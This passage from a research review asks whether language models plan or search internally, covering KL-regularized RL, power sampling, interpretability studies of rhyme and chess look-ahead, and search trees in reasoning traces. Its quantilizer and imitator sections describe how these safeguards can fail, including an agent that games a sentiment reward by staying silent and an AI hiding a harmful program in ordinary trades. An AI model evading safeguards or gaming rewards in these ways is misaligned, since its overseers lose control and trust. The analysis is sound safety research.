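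These figures describe the optimum, which training may never reach because the model learns only from the plans it samples. *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* (Shu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified version in which the developer draws one set of samples from the base model and trains on it repeatedly. If a correct answer has probability p, making it highly probable takes on the order of 1/p samples, and further passes over the same data cannot supply an answer that is missing from it.

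Their remedy is to sample again from the updated model and use it as the new reference. After k exact rounds the distribution is proportional to p(y) · exp(k·r(y)/β), so the penalty no longer keeps the model close to its starting point. At β = 0.1, three such rounds would in principle raise the probability of the slow-dough plan to 99 per cent. In practice, the first round cannot reinforce a plan that never appears in its samples. Repeated sampling helps if partial progress is rewarded. If a simulator rewarded the slow dough alone, training could make that step common, and finding the next unusual step would then take only about a thousand samples. If only the finished plan is rewarded, the model must still produce a one-in-128-billion plan by chance before training can reinforce it.

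Generalization could shorten the wait. The formula treats each request separately, whereas a real network uses the same weights for all of them. A model rewarded for suggesting frozen stock as energy storage in dairies might become more likely to suggest it for a bakery, even if it never did so during training. The mathematics of reweighting does not estimate this effect.

### Zero and practically zero

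People sometimes make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning can never leave the base model's support, the set of outputs with a probability above zero. This is true of the optimum above, because π*(y) is zero whenever p(y) is zero. Shu and colleagues point out that any model that gives such an output positive probability has an infinite KL divergence from the reference.

But a language model rarely gives a text probability zero. Its last layer produces a score for each token, and the softmax function exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the results. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every finite text that the generation rules permit has some probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash*. The sampling program can still introduce true zeros, because many such programs discard the least likely tokens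 before drawing one.

In this strict sense, support says almost nothing about ability. A network with random weights also has every theorem and every bakery plan in its support. Wu and colleagues therefore use a practical standard, under which a question is accessible if the model's chance of a verified success is above some threshold ε. If that chance is s, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

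1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

so successes much rarer than 1/n will seldom appear. Conversely, a run of n failures shows with 95 per cent confidence only that s is below about 3/n. After 8,192 failures, s could still be as high as one in 2,700. Training could easily find a solution that rare, but it would practically never find one with the probability of the slow-dough plan. Experiments that compare models before and after reinforcement learning have to allow for this, because an apparently new solution may merely have been uncommon.

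### Sharpening without a reward

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a base model's likelier answers more frequent, a similar effect might be possible without any reward. In *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), Karan and Du proposed sampling from the power distribution

p_α(y) = p(y)^α / Z, with α > 1

When α = 1, this is the base model. As α grows, probability concentrates on the most likely complete responses, which is called sharpening. The sharpened distribution is the reinforcement learning optimum when the reward is the model's own log-probability for the text, with α = 1 + 1/β.

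Sharpening makes exotic plans rarer. The ordinary ten-step plan was 125 million times more probable than the slow-dough plan, and sharpening with α = 2 squares that ratio to about 1.6 × 10¹⁶. The formula doesn't account for whether a plan works, so sharpening can help only where the model's more probable answers are also better.

Sharpening the distribution over complete plans does, however, take account of what follows each step. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes this from the common practice of lowering the temperature, which sharpens each next-token distribution separately. Suppose a model starts a plan with "replace the lights" 60 per cent of the time, followed by one of six equally likely continuations, and with "move production to the night" 40 per cent of the time, always followed by the same continuation. Sharpening only the first choice with α = 2 raises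 the probability of starting with the lights to 69 per cent. Sharpening complete plans with the same α gives night production 73 per cent, because its one complete plan has probability 0.4 and each of the six lighting plans has only 0.1. The choice of first step then depends on where it leads, as in a search, but the criterion is still likelihood.

Exact sampling from the power distribution is impractical for long texts, so existing methods approximate it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) argues that these approximations in practice search for likely text and are largely insensitive to α, so their successes are weak evidence for the formula. Sharpening also makes repeated attempts more alike. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) warns that this can hurt methods that draw several answers and compare them, even if a correct answer remains reachable.

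### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed using closeness to human-typical plans as a safeguard in a 2016 workshop paper. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes her proposal, the quantilizer, which is meant to limit the harm that a search for the highest score can do. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one weighted by how likely a person is to take them. It ranks the actions by expected utility and draws one at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. With q = 0.01, it picks from the top 1 per cent.

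For any harm an action might do, including harm that nobody thought of, the expected amount is at most 1/q times the amount expected under the base distribution. This guarantee holds because restricting the choice to a fraction q multiplies the probability of each remaining action by at most 1/q, and so multiplies the expected harm by at most 1/q. No other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. Best-of-n sampling has a similar guarantee, with n in place of 1/q.

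The parameter q controls both useful and harmful novelty. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 would have at most a 7.8 × 10⁻⁹ probability of choosing the slow-dough plan. It would choose the plan with certainty only if q were as small as the plan's probability under the base distribution, and the guarantee would then allow up to 128 billion times the base distribution's expected harm.

Taylor also noted that the result depends heavily on the choice of base distribution, and that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad consequences. Another weakness is that selection compounds over repeated decisions, as it does in stepwise search. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses each of ten steps separately, a particular sequence can become up to 10¹⁰ times more probable, although each choice looks only mildly selective. An AI that bought or sold one share every minute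 could encode a harmful computer program in its trades over a million minutes, even if each trade looked ordinary.

### Closeness to a learned imitator

Developers also use the KL penalty as a safeguard, to keep a model near behaviour that people trust. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that this safeguard can fail because the reference is, in practice, a model trained to predict people. If the reference were the people themselves, an act they never perform would have probability zero. Any model that might perform it would then have an infinite KL divergence, so the penalty would rule the act out completely.

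A model can have a small KL divergence from an imitator, and people a small divergence from that imitator, while the model's divergence from people is large. Suppose that people never do X, but the imitator assigns X a probability of 1 per cent. The divergence that pretraining minimizes, KL(people‖imitator), is then only about 0.01 nats. An exact copy of the imitator has zero divergence from it. But in the direction that the KL penalty uses, the copy's divergence from people, KL(copy‖people), is infinite because the copy sometimes does X.

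The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns an ideal imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a form of Bayesian prediction. It considers every computable hypothesis about how people act and gives each a prior weight of 2 to the power of minus its program's length in bits. Now take any hypothesis that fits the data, and write a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E occurs and then searches for actions that earn the agent's reward. If E has never happened, the data cannot distinguish the two, so their relative weights are still the prior ones. The variant's program is longer by at most

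Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ) + d

Here K(x) is the length of the shortest program that computes x, U is the agent's utility function (for example, its total reward), and d is a small constant. The term K(vξ) is included because the search requires vξ, the product of the target value v and the imitator's probability ξ for the history so far.

When E occurs, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking variants a share of at least about 2^−Δ. An agent trained with a KL penalty can then switch to that behaviour for a one-time penalty at most proportional to Δ, even if the people would never have acted that way. More training data barely helps, because the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

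In the factory example too, some of the selection is needed only once. The original figures gave each unusual step a probability of 0.001 even after the others had appeared. Suppose instead that one report in a thousand comes from an eccentric engineer who takes each of the three unusual steps half the time, and that nobody else takes them. The first unusual step is still very unlikely. But once it appears, the author must be the eccentric engineer, so the model can give each of the other two a probability of 0.5. The whole plan then has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and making it certain takes 13.8 nats of selection rather than 25.6.

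The theorem assumes an imitator that no computer could run and an unprecedented event that a short program can describe. It is a warning about safety only if nearly maximal reward requires bad behaviour and the agent is capable enough to find that behaviour. It proves that a reward-seeking policy exists with little divergence from the imitator, but not that training would reach it. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic, but they regard a failure in such careful reasoning as a reason for caution about real systems. A finite network could give the strange variants much less probability than the ideal imitator does, or it could give them more.

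One experiment tested whether anything similar happens in practice, using an agent trained on top of the base model Mixtral-8x7B. The agent played a teacher and earned more reward the more positive a simulated student's replies were, according to an automatic rating. Its total KL divergence from the base model was capped at 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply earned a neutral score of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few silences, after which the base model itself gave further silences a higher probability. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies into the conversation. With 10 nats, it adopted this strategy only partly.

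A budget of 10 nats can make a 1-in-22,000 event certain, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that one in 22,000 real teaching conversations resembles the agent's. GPT-3.5 rated the base model's teaching transcripts above the 20-nat agent's in 89 per cent of comparisons. Lengthening the conversations while keeping the total budget fixed lowered the average divergence per token but did not lower the share of silences, so a small per-token average can be misleading.

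The experiment supports the claim that an agent can make a lasting change in its behaviour while incurring a penalty only once. As the authors acknowledge, it does not show that a search for reward is simple enough for a real model to adopt with only a small penalty. Silence is also very different from the slow-dough plan. It is unlike what a teacher would do, but exploiting a poor reward this way takes no inventiveness.

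As an alternative, Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently credible hypothesis about people, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If the true description of the people is among the credible hypotheses, an act they would never perform gets probability zero, and a finite KL budget then rules it out. Nobody yet knows how to build a practical version. The method would also exclude the slow-dough plan if even one credible hypothesis gave that plan zero probability. Cohen and colleagues accept that penalties strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

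## Studies of the networks' internal activations

The formulas for selection use only a model's output probabilities, so they apply equally whether or not the model compares plans before it writes. To find out whether it does, researchers examine its activations, which are the numbers its layers compute during a forward pass.

### A test for internal search

To count as searching internally, a network has to pass a test with three parts:

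1. Its activations represent at least two candidates for the problem at hand.
2. They also represent an evaluation of each candidate, based on where that candidate would lead.
3. The choice depends on the evaluations, so changing one of them can change what the model writes.

The evaluation must concern what a candidate would lead to. Every forward pass ends by scoring all possible next tokens, so every language model would pass the test if any score counted. Suppose the bread factory's assistant represents both LED lighting and the slow dough before it begins to write, along with an estimate of what each would save. If a researcher lowers the estimate for the lighting and the assistant then recommends the dough, it passes. If it recommends the lighting only because consultants usually mention it first, it fails, even if its activations also represent the dough.

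Researchers use two kinds of tool. A probe is a small model that they train to read some property off the activations. From the activations h at one position, a typical probe computes

softmax(W·h + b)

which gives a probability for each possible answer, such as each word that might end the next line. The weights W and b come from training. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always counts 0, 2, 4, 6. A probe could probably predict its output many tokens ahead, although counting requires no planning.

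A causal intervention changes the activations during a run to see whether the output changes. Researchers can suppress a pattern, amplify it, or replace it with the pattern from a run on another prompt, which is called activation patching. In steering, they add a vector such as

v = 1.5 × (average activations for lines ending in -ight − average activations for lines ending in -ing)

Researchers often look for patterns worth changing by training an auxiliary network that breaks the activations down into features. Most features are inactive at any moment, and each ideally responds to a single concept. If changing a pattern alters the output as predicted, the pattern can influence the output. However, a strong intervention may push the network into a state it would never reach on its own.

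### Rhymes in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence of planning inside a language model comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked for a rhyming couplet and supplied the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, which suggests that the model selected candidate rhymes before generating the second line rather than only when it reached the end.

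When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended in "a powerful habit" instead. The words leading up to the rhyme also changed, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting the comparison with "like". The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the line ended in the inserted word 70 per cent of the time. In the carrot couplet, such steering worked only when applied at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. Their tools may have missed such features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

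The activations represent two candidate words, and the line's ending depends on those representations, which is part of what a search involves. But the experiments do not show that the model estimated how good a line each word would allow. The model may have chosen "rabbit" simply because the carrot in the first line activated that word more strongly. The planned item is also a single word at the end of a seven-word line, and both candidates are rhymes that a person would readily think of.

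### The same mechanism in open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that the Anthropic evidence is a few examples from a proprietary model, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. Several groups have looked for the same mechanism in models with public weights.

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot couplet to Google's small Gemma-2-2B model. They counted a feature as planning if it pointed to a future token and if suppressing it early removed that token from the output and changed the words leading up to it. Gemma completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no feature met both conditions, so a model can evidently produce a good rhyme by improvising. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word, where cues from the sound of "grab it" seemed to combine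 with the idea of a compulsion.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) shows especially clearly that a model can contain information without using it. Ma and Rui studied 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Using 1,000 couplets, they trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at the line break. In the largest model of each family, these probes clearly outperformed probes at the next position. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, doing so in 63 per cent of samples at the most effective layer. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 48 to 78 per cent, because the test used only five pairs of prompts. The other 13 models switched in at most 7 per cent of samples, even when every layer at the line break was patched.

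In Gemma-3-27B, most of the effect depended on five attention heads, components that move information between positions in the text, which carried the rhyme from the last word of the first line to the line break. The other models continued to use information from that last word directly, and patching it changed the rhyme in about three quarters of samples for the largest Qwen and Llama models. This alone is not evidence of planning, because replacing "fright" with "fear" inside the network changes the task, and a model that improvised would also try to rhyme with "fear".

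The same caution applies to some of the evidence from Maar and colleagues, who tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and concluded that implicit planning is universal. Steering at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Their stronger evidence comes from the words between the line break and the rhyme. They removed the final word from second lines the models had written and had the model supply a new ending without seeing the first line. In every model, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme family more often than chance would predict. Lines written under steering led to the rhyme they were steered towards about as often as ordinary lines led to theirs. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When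 steered towards -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in the Qwen-3 models they tested, which ranged from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They steered the models by weakening the features for the original rhyme and amplifying those for a new one. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40 per cent of the time, while the best model rhymed about 60 per cent of the time without steering. But the steered lines suited the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. When the researchers removed the last word and left the steering on, the models supplied the new rhyme about equally often after original and steered lines. With the steering off, they returned to the original rhyme after nearly 60 per cent of the steered lines.

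This disagreement comes partly from the tests. Maar and colleagues hid the first line and counted any above-chance tendency towards the rhyme as evidence of planning. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line visible and tested whether a new line suited the new rhyme better than the old line did, which is a stricter standard. Their automatic method also missed some of the rhyming features, which may have weakened their steering. Both groups found more planning in larger models. Most likely, many open models adjust a line somewhat to fit its rhyme, but few settle on the rhyme at the line break, as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to do.

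### Articles and computer programs

The evidence for planning one or two tokens ahead is stronger. Hanna and Ameisen gave the Qwen-3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun to come, "accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model correctly chose "an" more than 80 per cent of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". When a model had chosen correctly, suppressing the features for the coming noun made "an" less likely. When it had failed, amplifying those features fivefold made "an" more likely, while amplifying random features did not. The interventions hardly affected sentences that needed "a", presumably because the models choose "a" by default. Maar and colleagues also found, in all 23 of their models, that steering towards a different noun changed the article before it.

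A model can compute a later word without using it to choose the earlier words that depend on it. In sentences about how many dogs are left, the smaller Qwen models could compute the number but still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog". Hanna and Ameisen think planning is hard for a network to learn, so each kind appears only when it reduces the training loss enough. They found different mechanisms for articles and couplets, and no general planning mechanism shared by both.

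Computer programs offer something closer to a plan of action. Nainani and colleagues examined 60 programming tasks that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B had solved, and found that it planned in some places and improvised in others, sometimes switching from one token to the next. One task asked for the nth tetrahedral number, the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with n layers. The model used the formula

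n(n + 1)(n + 2) / 6

A feature already indicated the 2 in (n + 2) when the model predicted the first bracket. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model wrote a recursive function instead, and the program failed its tests.

Here the feature influenced which method the program used, not just how a phrase ended. But the alternative method appeared only after the suppression, and nothing indicates that the model had previously considered it and judged it worse, so the example does not meet the test for search. The base version of Gemma also solved the tasks that needed only improvisation, but it did worse on those that involved planning. Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning, the further training that makes a model follow requests, refined an existing ability.

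### Distance and alternatives

A long plan has to cover many steps, and comparing plans requires more than one of them. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, studied both properties in small transformers that they trained themselves. They compressed the activations into a limited set of codes and measured the mutual information between codes,

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) · log [p(a, b) / (p(a) · p(b))]

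which is the amount by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. In text from an artificial grammar, the activations for the prompt carried information mainly about the next few tokens, and by ten tokens further on it had fallen to about a fifth. The pattern was different when the network had to find a path through a graph, a set of points with connections between some of them. On short paths, the prompt activations carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the network had partly worked backwards from the goal.

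Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy. When the network wrote one correct path, its earlier activations also carried information about the other. On paths of four points, they carried 7.6 times as much information about the unused correct path as about the decoy. On paths of six points, the ratio was 1.45, and the network's accuracy fell from 92 to 60 per cent. Networks trained to predict several tokens at once reached 85 per cent accuracy on the longer paths, with a ratio of 1.82.

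These networks seem to represent alternatives, but both alternatives were correct, so evaluating them would not have identified a better path. A network that marked every point leading to the goal might produce the same ratios. Mutual information, like a probe, cannot show that the network used what it represented.

A plan may also change while the model is writing. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of 60 randomly chosen British adults in a row. The activations predicted nearby guesses much better than distant ones. But predictions of guesses eight tokens ahead improved as the list grew, eventually explaining nearly 80 per cent of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen. Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person leaves the model uncertain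 about the right continuation, and its plan shifts until it has written enough text of its own.

A simpler explanation is that the lists became repetitive. The models always chose the most likely token, which often leads to repetition, and a repeating list is predictable without a plan. A second experiment, in which the models continued a list of random numbers, gave the theory partial support. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after genuine samples and 9.4 after samples it produced itself. For Qwen, none of the seven corresponding differences was statistically significant. Neither experiment intervened on the activations.

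### A looped network that changes its answer

A looped network runs some of its layers repeatedly, so it isn't limited to a single pass through a fixed number of layers. Huginn, a looped language model with 3.5 billion parameters, has two initial layers, four layers that it can run many times, and two final layers. Cui and Ye (2026), in *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, gave Huginn 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and ran the loop 30 times on each. Huginn's developers had trained it with varying numbers of loops, so its final layers can turn the activations after any loop into probabilities for the four answers.

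Cui and Ye counted a backtrack when one answer led for at least three loops, then a different answer led for at least three and became the final choice. This happened in 32 per cent of cases. Asked what starfish are, for example, the model first favoured "fish", then "echinoderm". In 72 per cent of backtracks, the answer dropped was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Chance would be 25 per cent among all four options, or 33 per cent among the three wrong ones. The probabilities took 54 per cent more loops to settle when the wrong options were plausible than when they were absurd. When no option was correct, the probabilities stayed spread out.

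Cui and Ye report that accuracy was 34 per cent higher with backtracking than without it, although only 52 per cent of backtracks ended on the correct answer. They conclude that backtracking makes the model more accurate, but they did not test whether preventing it lowered accuracy. The questions on which the model backtracked may also have differed from the others in other ways.

Choosing among given answers is at most one part of planning. The question supplies the candidates, and none of them is a sequence of actions with consequences to work out. The changing probabilities don't show that the model is searching either, because any process that accumulates evidence gradually can change its leading answer without evaluating each option separately. If the manager listed both LED lighting and the slow dough, a looped model might choose well between them, but that wouldn't show whether it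 could have thought of the dough itself.

### Look-ahead in games

Networks trained on games provide better evidence of looking ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network that suggests moves in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. In positions where the network found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Changing the activations on the squares of future moves had an unusually large effect on the network's choice. Some attention heads also carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. The network therefore uses its representations of future moves to choose its current move.

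Jenner and colleagues selected puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so their results don't show how often the network looks ahead. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. Cruz also found evidence that it considers several sequences of moves, as a search would. But the network's final choice may not follow the look-ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the analysis on puzzles that the network "forgets" and attributes the failures to learned priors overriding the look-ahead.

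A similar result comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning, without an explicit model of how its actions change the game. The researchers found plans in the agent's activations and steered the agent by altering them. They define this kind of planning as choosing actions by predicting and evaluating their consequences, which is close to the test for internal search.

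These studies show that training can produce look-ahead inside a network. However, the networks learned from games, which have fixed rules, a clear goal and a short list of legal moves. Pretraining on text rewards good predictions rather than good moves.

### Paths through graphs

Path-finding in graphs is a simpler test of whether a transformer can learn to search. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan (2024), cited by Hanna and Ameisen, suggest that the usual training method, teacher forcing, reduces the pressure to plan because the network always receives the correct earlier tokens. Suppose the correct route is A, C, F, H. By the time the network has to predict F, the training text has already supplied C, so it only needs to look up where C leads. Choosing C is the difficult step, but a mistake there doesn't make the network's later predictions any worse. Hanna and Ameisen think that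 reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. According to Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, Bachmann and Nagarajan improved performance by training models to solve the problem backwards from the goal.

*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024) reports that transformers can learn to search graphs if given suitable training examples. The researchers analysed the trained network and found that it stores, for each point, the set of points reachable from it, and then merges these sets. If the sets cover everything within four steps of each point, one merger can extend them to eight. The distance can double with each merger, so six mergers could in principle cover 64 steps. This agrees with theoretical work, cited in *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), which suggests that the number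 of layers needed grows only logarithmically.

A network that used these sets to choose its next step would nearly pass the test for internal search. It would treat the neighbouring points as candidates and evaluate each by whether the goal was reachable from it. This would identify which steps could lead to the goal, but not which route was cheapest or safest. The method would also be limited to small graphs. The task became harder for the transformers to learn as the graphs grew, and making the models larger did not help. Letting them write out intermediate steps did not remove the difficulty.

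Later work suggests that transformers can learn graph connectivity only under some conditions. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that they need the right training data, and *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* finds that success depends on the kind of graph. Internet text isn't designed to teach graph search, so a language model may not learn it from pretraining even if its architecture allows it.

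### Finding a comparison of long plans

Studies of activations have shown that a language model can represent a word before writing it and choose some of the words leading up to it to fit. They have not yet shown a language model comparing long plans. Such a comparison would be hard to find with current methods, which mostly start from one output token and trace what produced it. No single token represents the whole slow-dough plan. Hanna and Ameisen propose starting instead from a direction in the activations that corresponds to a larger act, such as making a particular suggestion, but few studies have tried this. They also used only simple tasks because Qwen-3 14B struggles with complex planning, so more capable models may contain mechanisms that these experiments could not reveal. A model that reasons in writing can also write out much of the comparison.

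## Studies of the reasoning that models write out

A reasoning model may write pages of options, objections and second thoughts before it commits to a plan. Researchers can apply the test for internal search to this text too, by checking whether it includes several candidate plans and an evaluation of where each would lead, and whether it affects the choice. The effect on the choice is the hardest to establish. People write phrases like "alternatively" and "wait, that won't work" when they think on paper, so a model of human writing might produce them and then give the same answer it would have given without them.

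### Search trees from a board game

*Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, published by Sixing Chen, Ji-An Li and colleagues in May 2026, tested this with a board game called four-in-a-row. Two players take turns placing pieces on a grid of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a line wins. Unlike in Connect Four, a piece can go on any empty square. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, according to *Disentangling the Component Processes in Complex Planning Impairments Following Ventromedial Prefrontal Lesions*, so no player can examine them all. Chess would be a poorer test of models, because their training data contains so much about it that they may rely on memory.

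The researchers held a tournament of 1,404 games in which each of 27 models played every other model four times. The proprietary models returned only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose reasoning was fully accessible. These models produced 9,696 reasoning traces, and GPT-5 converted each one into a search tree. If a model wrote that it could play on one square and the opponent would then block on another, those two moves became a branch. For 140 traces, the researchers compared GPT-5's trees with trees that a person had made by hand. The average similarity was 0.956, where 1 means identical, and three quarters of the pairs matched exactly.

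Models that wrote larger search trees won more often. With the same weights, GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more at its high reasoning setting than at its medium one. Chen and colleagues regard this as causal evidence that more search improves play. But a model that can use more tokens can also read the board more carefully, so the larger trees may not explain the whole gain.

The trees were shallow. Their average maximum depth ranged from 1.00 to 3.48 plies across models, with a mean of 1.78, where a ply is one move by one player. Most of the models therefore seldom looked beyond the opponent's reply. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) fitted a search model to people's moves and estimated that people look 4 to 6 plies ahead, and further as their skill increases. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used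 the same data in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* to build a model of an expert player, which searches to a depth of about 5. They report that people who are new to a game use a faster and flatter kind of simulation, which is closer to what the language models wrote.

The number of first moves a model considered (its breadth) predicted its win rate (p = 0.0025). Depth did not significantly predict win rate once the researchers controlled for breadth (p = 0.82). The analysis covered only 14 models, and depth and breadth were correlated, so it could have missed a modest benefit from depth.

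### Which part of the tree predicts the move

A language model may write down a deep line of play without using it to choose its move. To test for this, Chen and colleagues compared several rules for choosing a move from a tree. All the rules use the same function h, which scores a position by a weighted count of features such as two or three pieces in a row and pieces near the centre. The researchers estimated the weights from each model's moves.

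Suppose a trace considers two moves, A and B, and two replies to each. A looks stronger at first, but one of the replies to it is very damaging:

| Move | Score right after the move | Scores after the two replies | Full-tree value | Myopic value | Discount value (γ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −4 and 2 | −4 | 5 | 3.2 |
| B | 3 | 1 and 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.6 |

The full-tree model assumes that the opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the player. It therefore gives A a value of −4 and B a value of 1, and prefers B. In a deeper tree it would carry scores up from the last positions in the same way, taking the highest score where the player moves and the lowest where the opponent does. The myopic model ignores the replies and prefers A. The discount model mixes the two:

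V(s) = (1 − γ) · h(s) + γ · (the value of the best next move for whoever is to play)

It is the myopic model when γ = 0 and the full-tree model when γ = 1. In this example, it ranks A highest when γ is below 2/7 (about 0.29).

Each model converts these values into probabilities with the softmax function. The myopic model gives A a probability of 88 per cent, whereas the full-tree model gives it less than 1 per cent. If a language model wrote out this tree and then played A, that would be strong evidence that it had not used the replies. The researchers added up such evidence over all the moves.

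The myopic model fitted better than the full-tree model for all 13 language models with enough data. On turns where only one of the two predicted the move correctly, the myopic model was right 1,236 times and the full-tree model 512 times. The fitted value of γ was close to zero for every language model. Van Opheusden and colleagues had found that the full-tree model fitted human players better.

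That last result depends partly on how one scores positions. When Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with a more general set of features, γ was zero for 10 of the 13 language models. For the other three, it was 0.21 (GPT-OSS-120B at the high setting), 0.23 (DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking) and 0.44 (GPT-OSS-120B at the medium setting). The myopic model still beat the full-tree model in every case, but a few of the language models may make some use of what they write about later moves.

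A myopic player also takes the future into account, because its scoring function counts the opponent's threats, and three in a row is a threat only because of what the opponent can do next. A player who has learned to see three in a row as dangerous doesn't need to work out the reply each time. The models that gave more weight to the opponent's threats won more often. On this evidence, the language models search only about one move deep and rely on a learned evaluation for everything after that. The chess network of Ruoss and colleagues works similarly, except that the program around it makes it rate every legal move, while a language model rates only the moves it generates.

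Knowing which moves a model had considered in its trace improved the predictions most for models that considered few. Chen and colleagues conclude that the decisive step for these models is proposing candidates. If the bread factory's assistant planned like this, it would list a few measures and compare their first effects. It might never list the slow dough. If it did, it would probably score the plan badly, because some of the plan's steps lose money until the others are in place.

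### Deleting parts of the reasoning

The researchers also edited the reasoning of three language models to see whether this changed their moves. Claude Opus 4.7 labelled each paragraph with the candidate move discussed and the depth of lookahead in plies. The researchers then removed some paragraphs, gave the rest back to the model, and had it choose a move with almost no room for further reasoning. The ranges below cover the three models.

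| What the researchers removed | Moves that changed |
|---|---|
| The final decision only | 0.0–2.1% |
| The final decision and the largest branch about a rejected move | 0.0–1.2% |
| The final decision and the whole branch about the chosen move | 32.0–60.2% |
| The same, with paragraphs about first moves put back | 2.5–4.5% |
| The same, with paragraphs about the opponent's replies put back as well | 2.1–3.7% |

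Removing the branch about the chosen move changed a third or more of the decisions, so the written reasoning clearly matters. The models still chose the same move in 40 to 68 per cent of cases, possibly because they still had their description of the board and its threats.

Putting back the paragraphs about first moves restored nearly all the original choices, and putting back the deeper paragraphs made almost no further difference. Chen and colleagues infer that deeper look-ahead has a negligible effect. However, a paragraph that mentions only the first move can also contain a verdict, such as that the move looks strong, and the model may have reached that verdict by working through the replies in a paragraph that is now missing. A stricter experiment would delete each piece of look-ahead as soon as the model had written it, then let the model continue reasoning.

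The fitted models don't have this weakness. If the replies had determined the verdicts, the full-tree model should have predicted the moves better, provided its scoring of positions was roughly right. The two methods together provide better evidence for shallow search than either does alone.

Chen and colleagues consider three possible reasons why a model would write out a line of play and then ignore it. Transformers may be poor at carrying values back up a tree whose parts are scattered through a long text. They may have learned a different rule, such as reacting to the most obvious threat. Or they may be right to ignore distant positions, because they often predict them wrongly. Chen and colleagues add that extra thought uses up a person's time, whereas a language model may have had little reason to drop deliberation that doesn't help.

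They also acknowledge that the study covers a single game and that the human and model trees come from different methods. A person asked to think aloud might look four plies ahead and mention only two, so the difference in depth is less certain than it appears. The study also could not examine the reasoning of the proprietary models in the tournament, such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

### Exploration in other tasks

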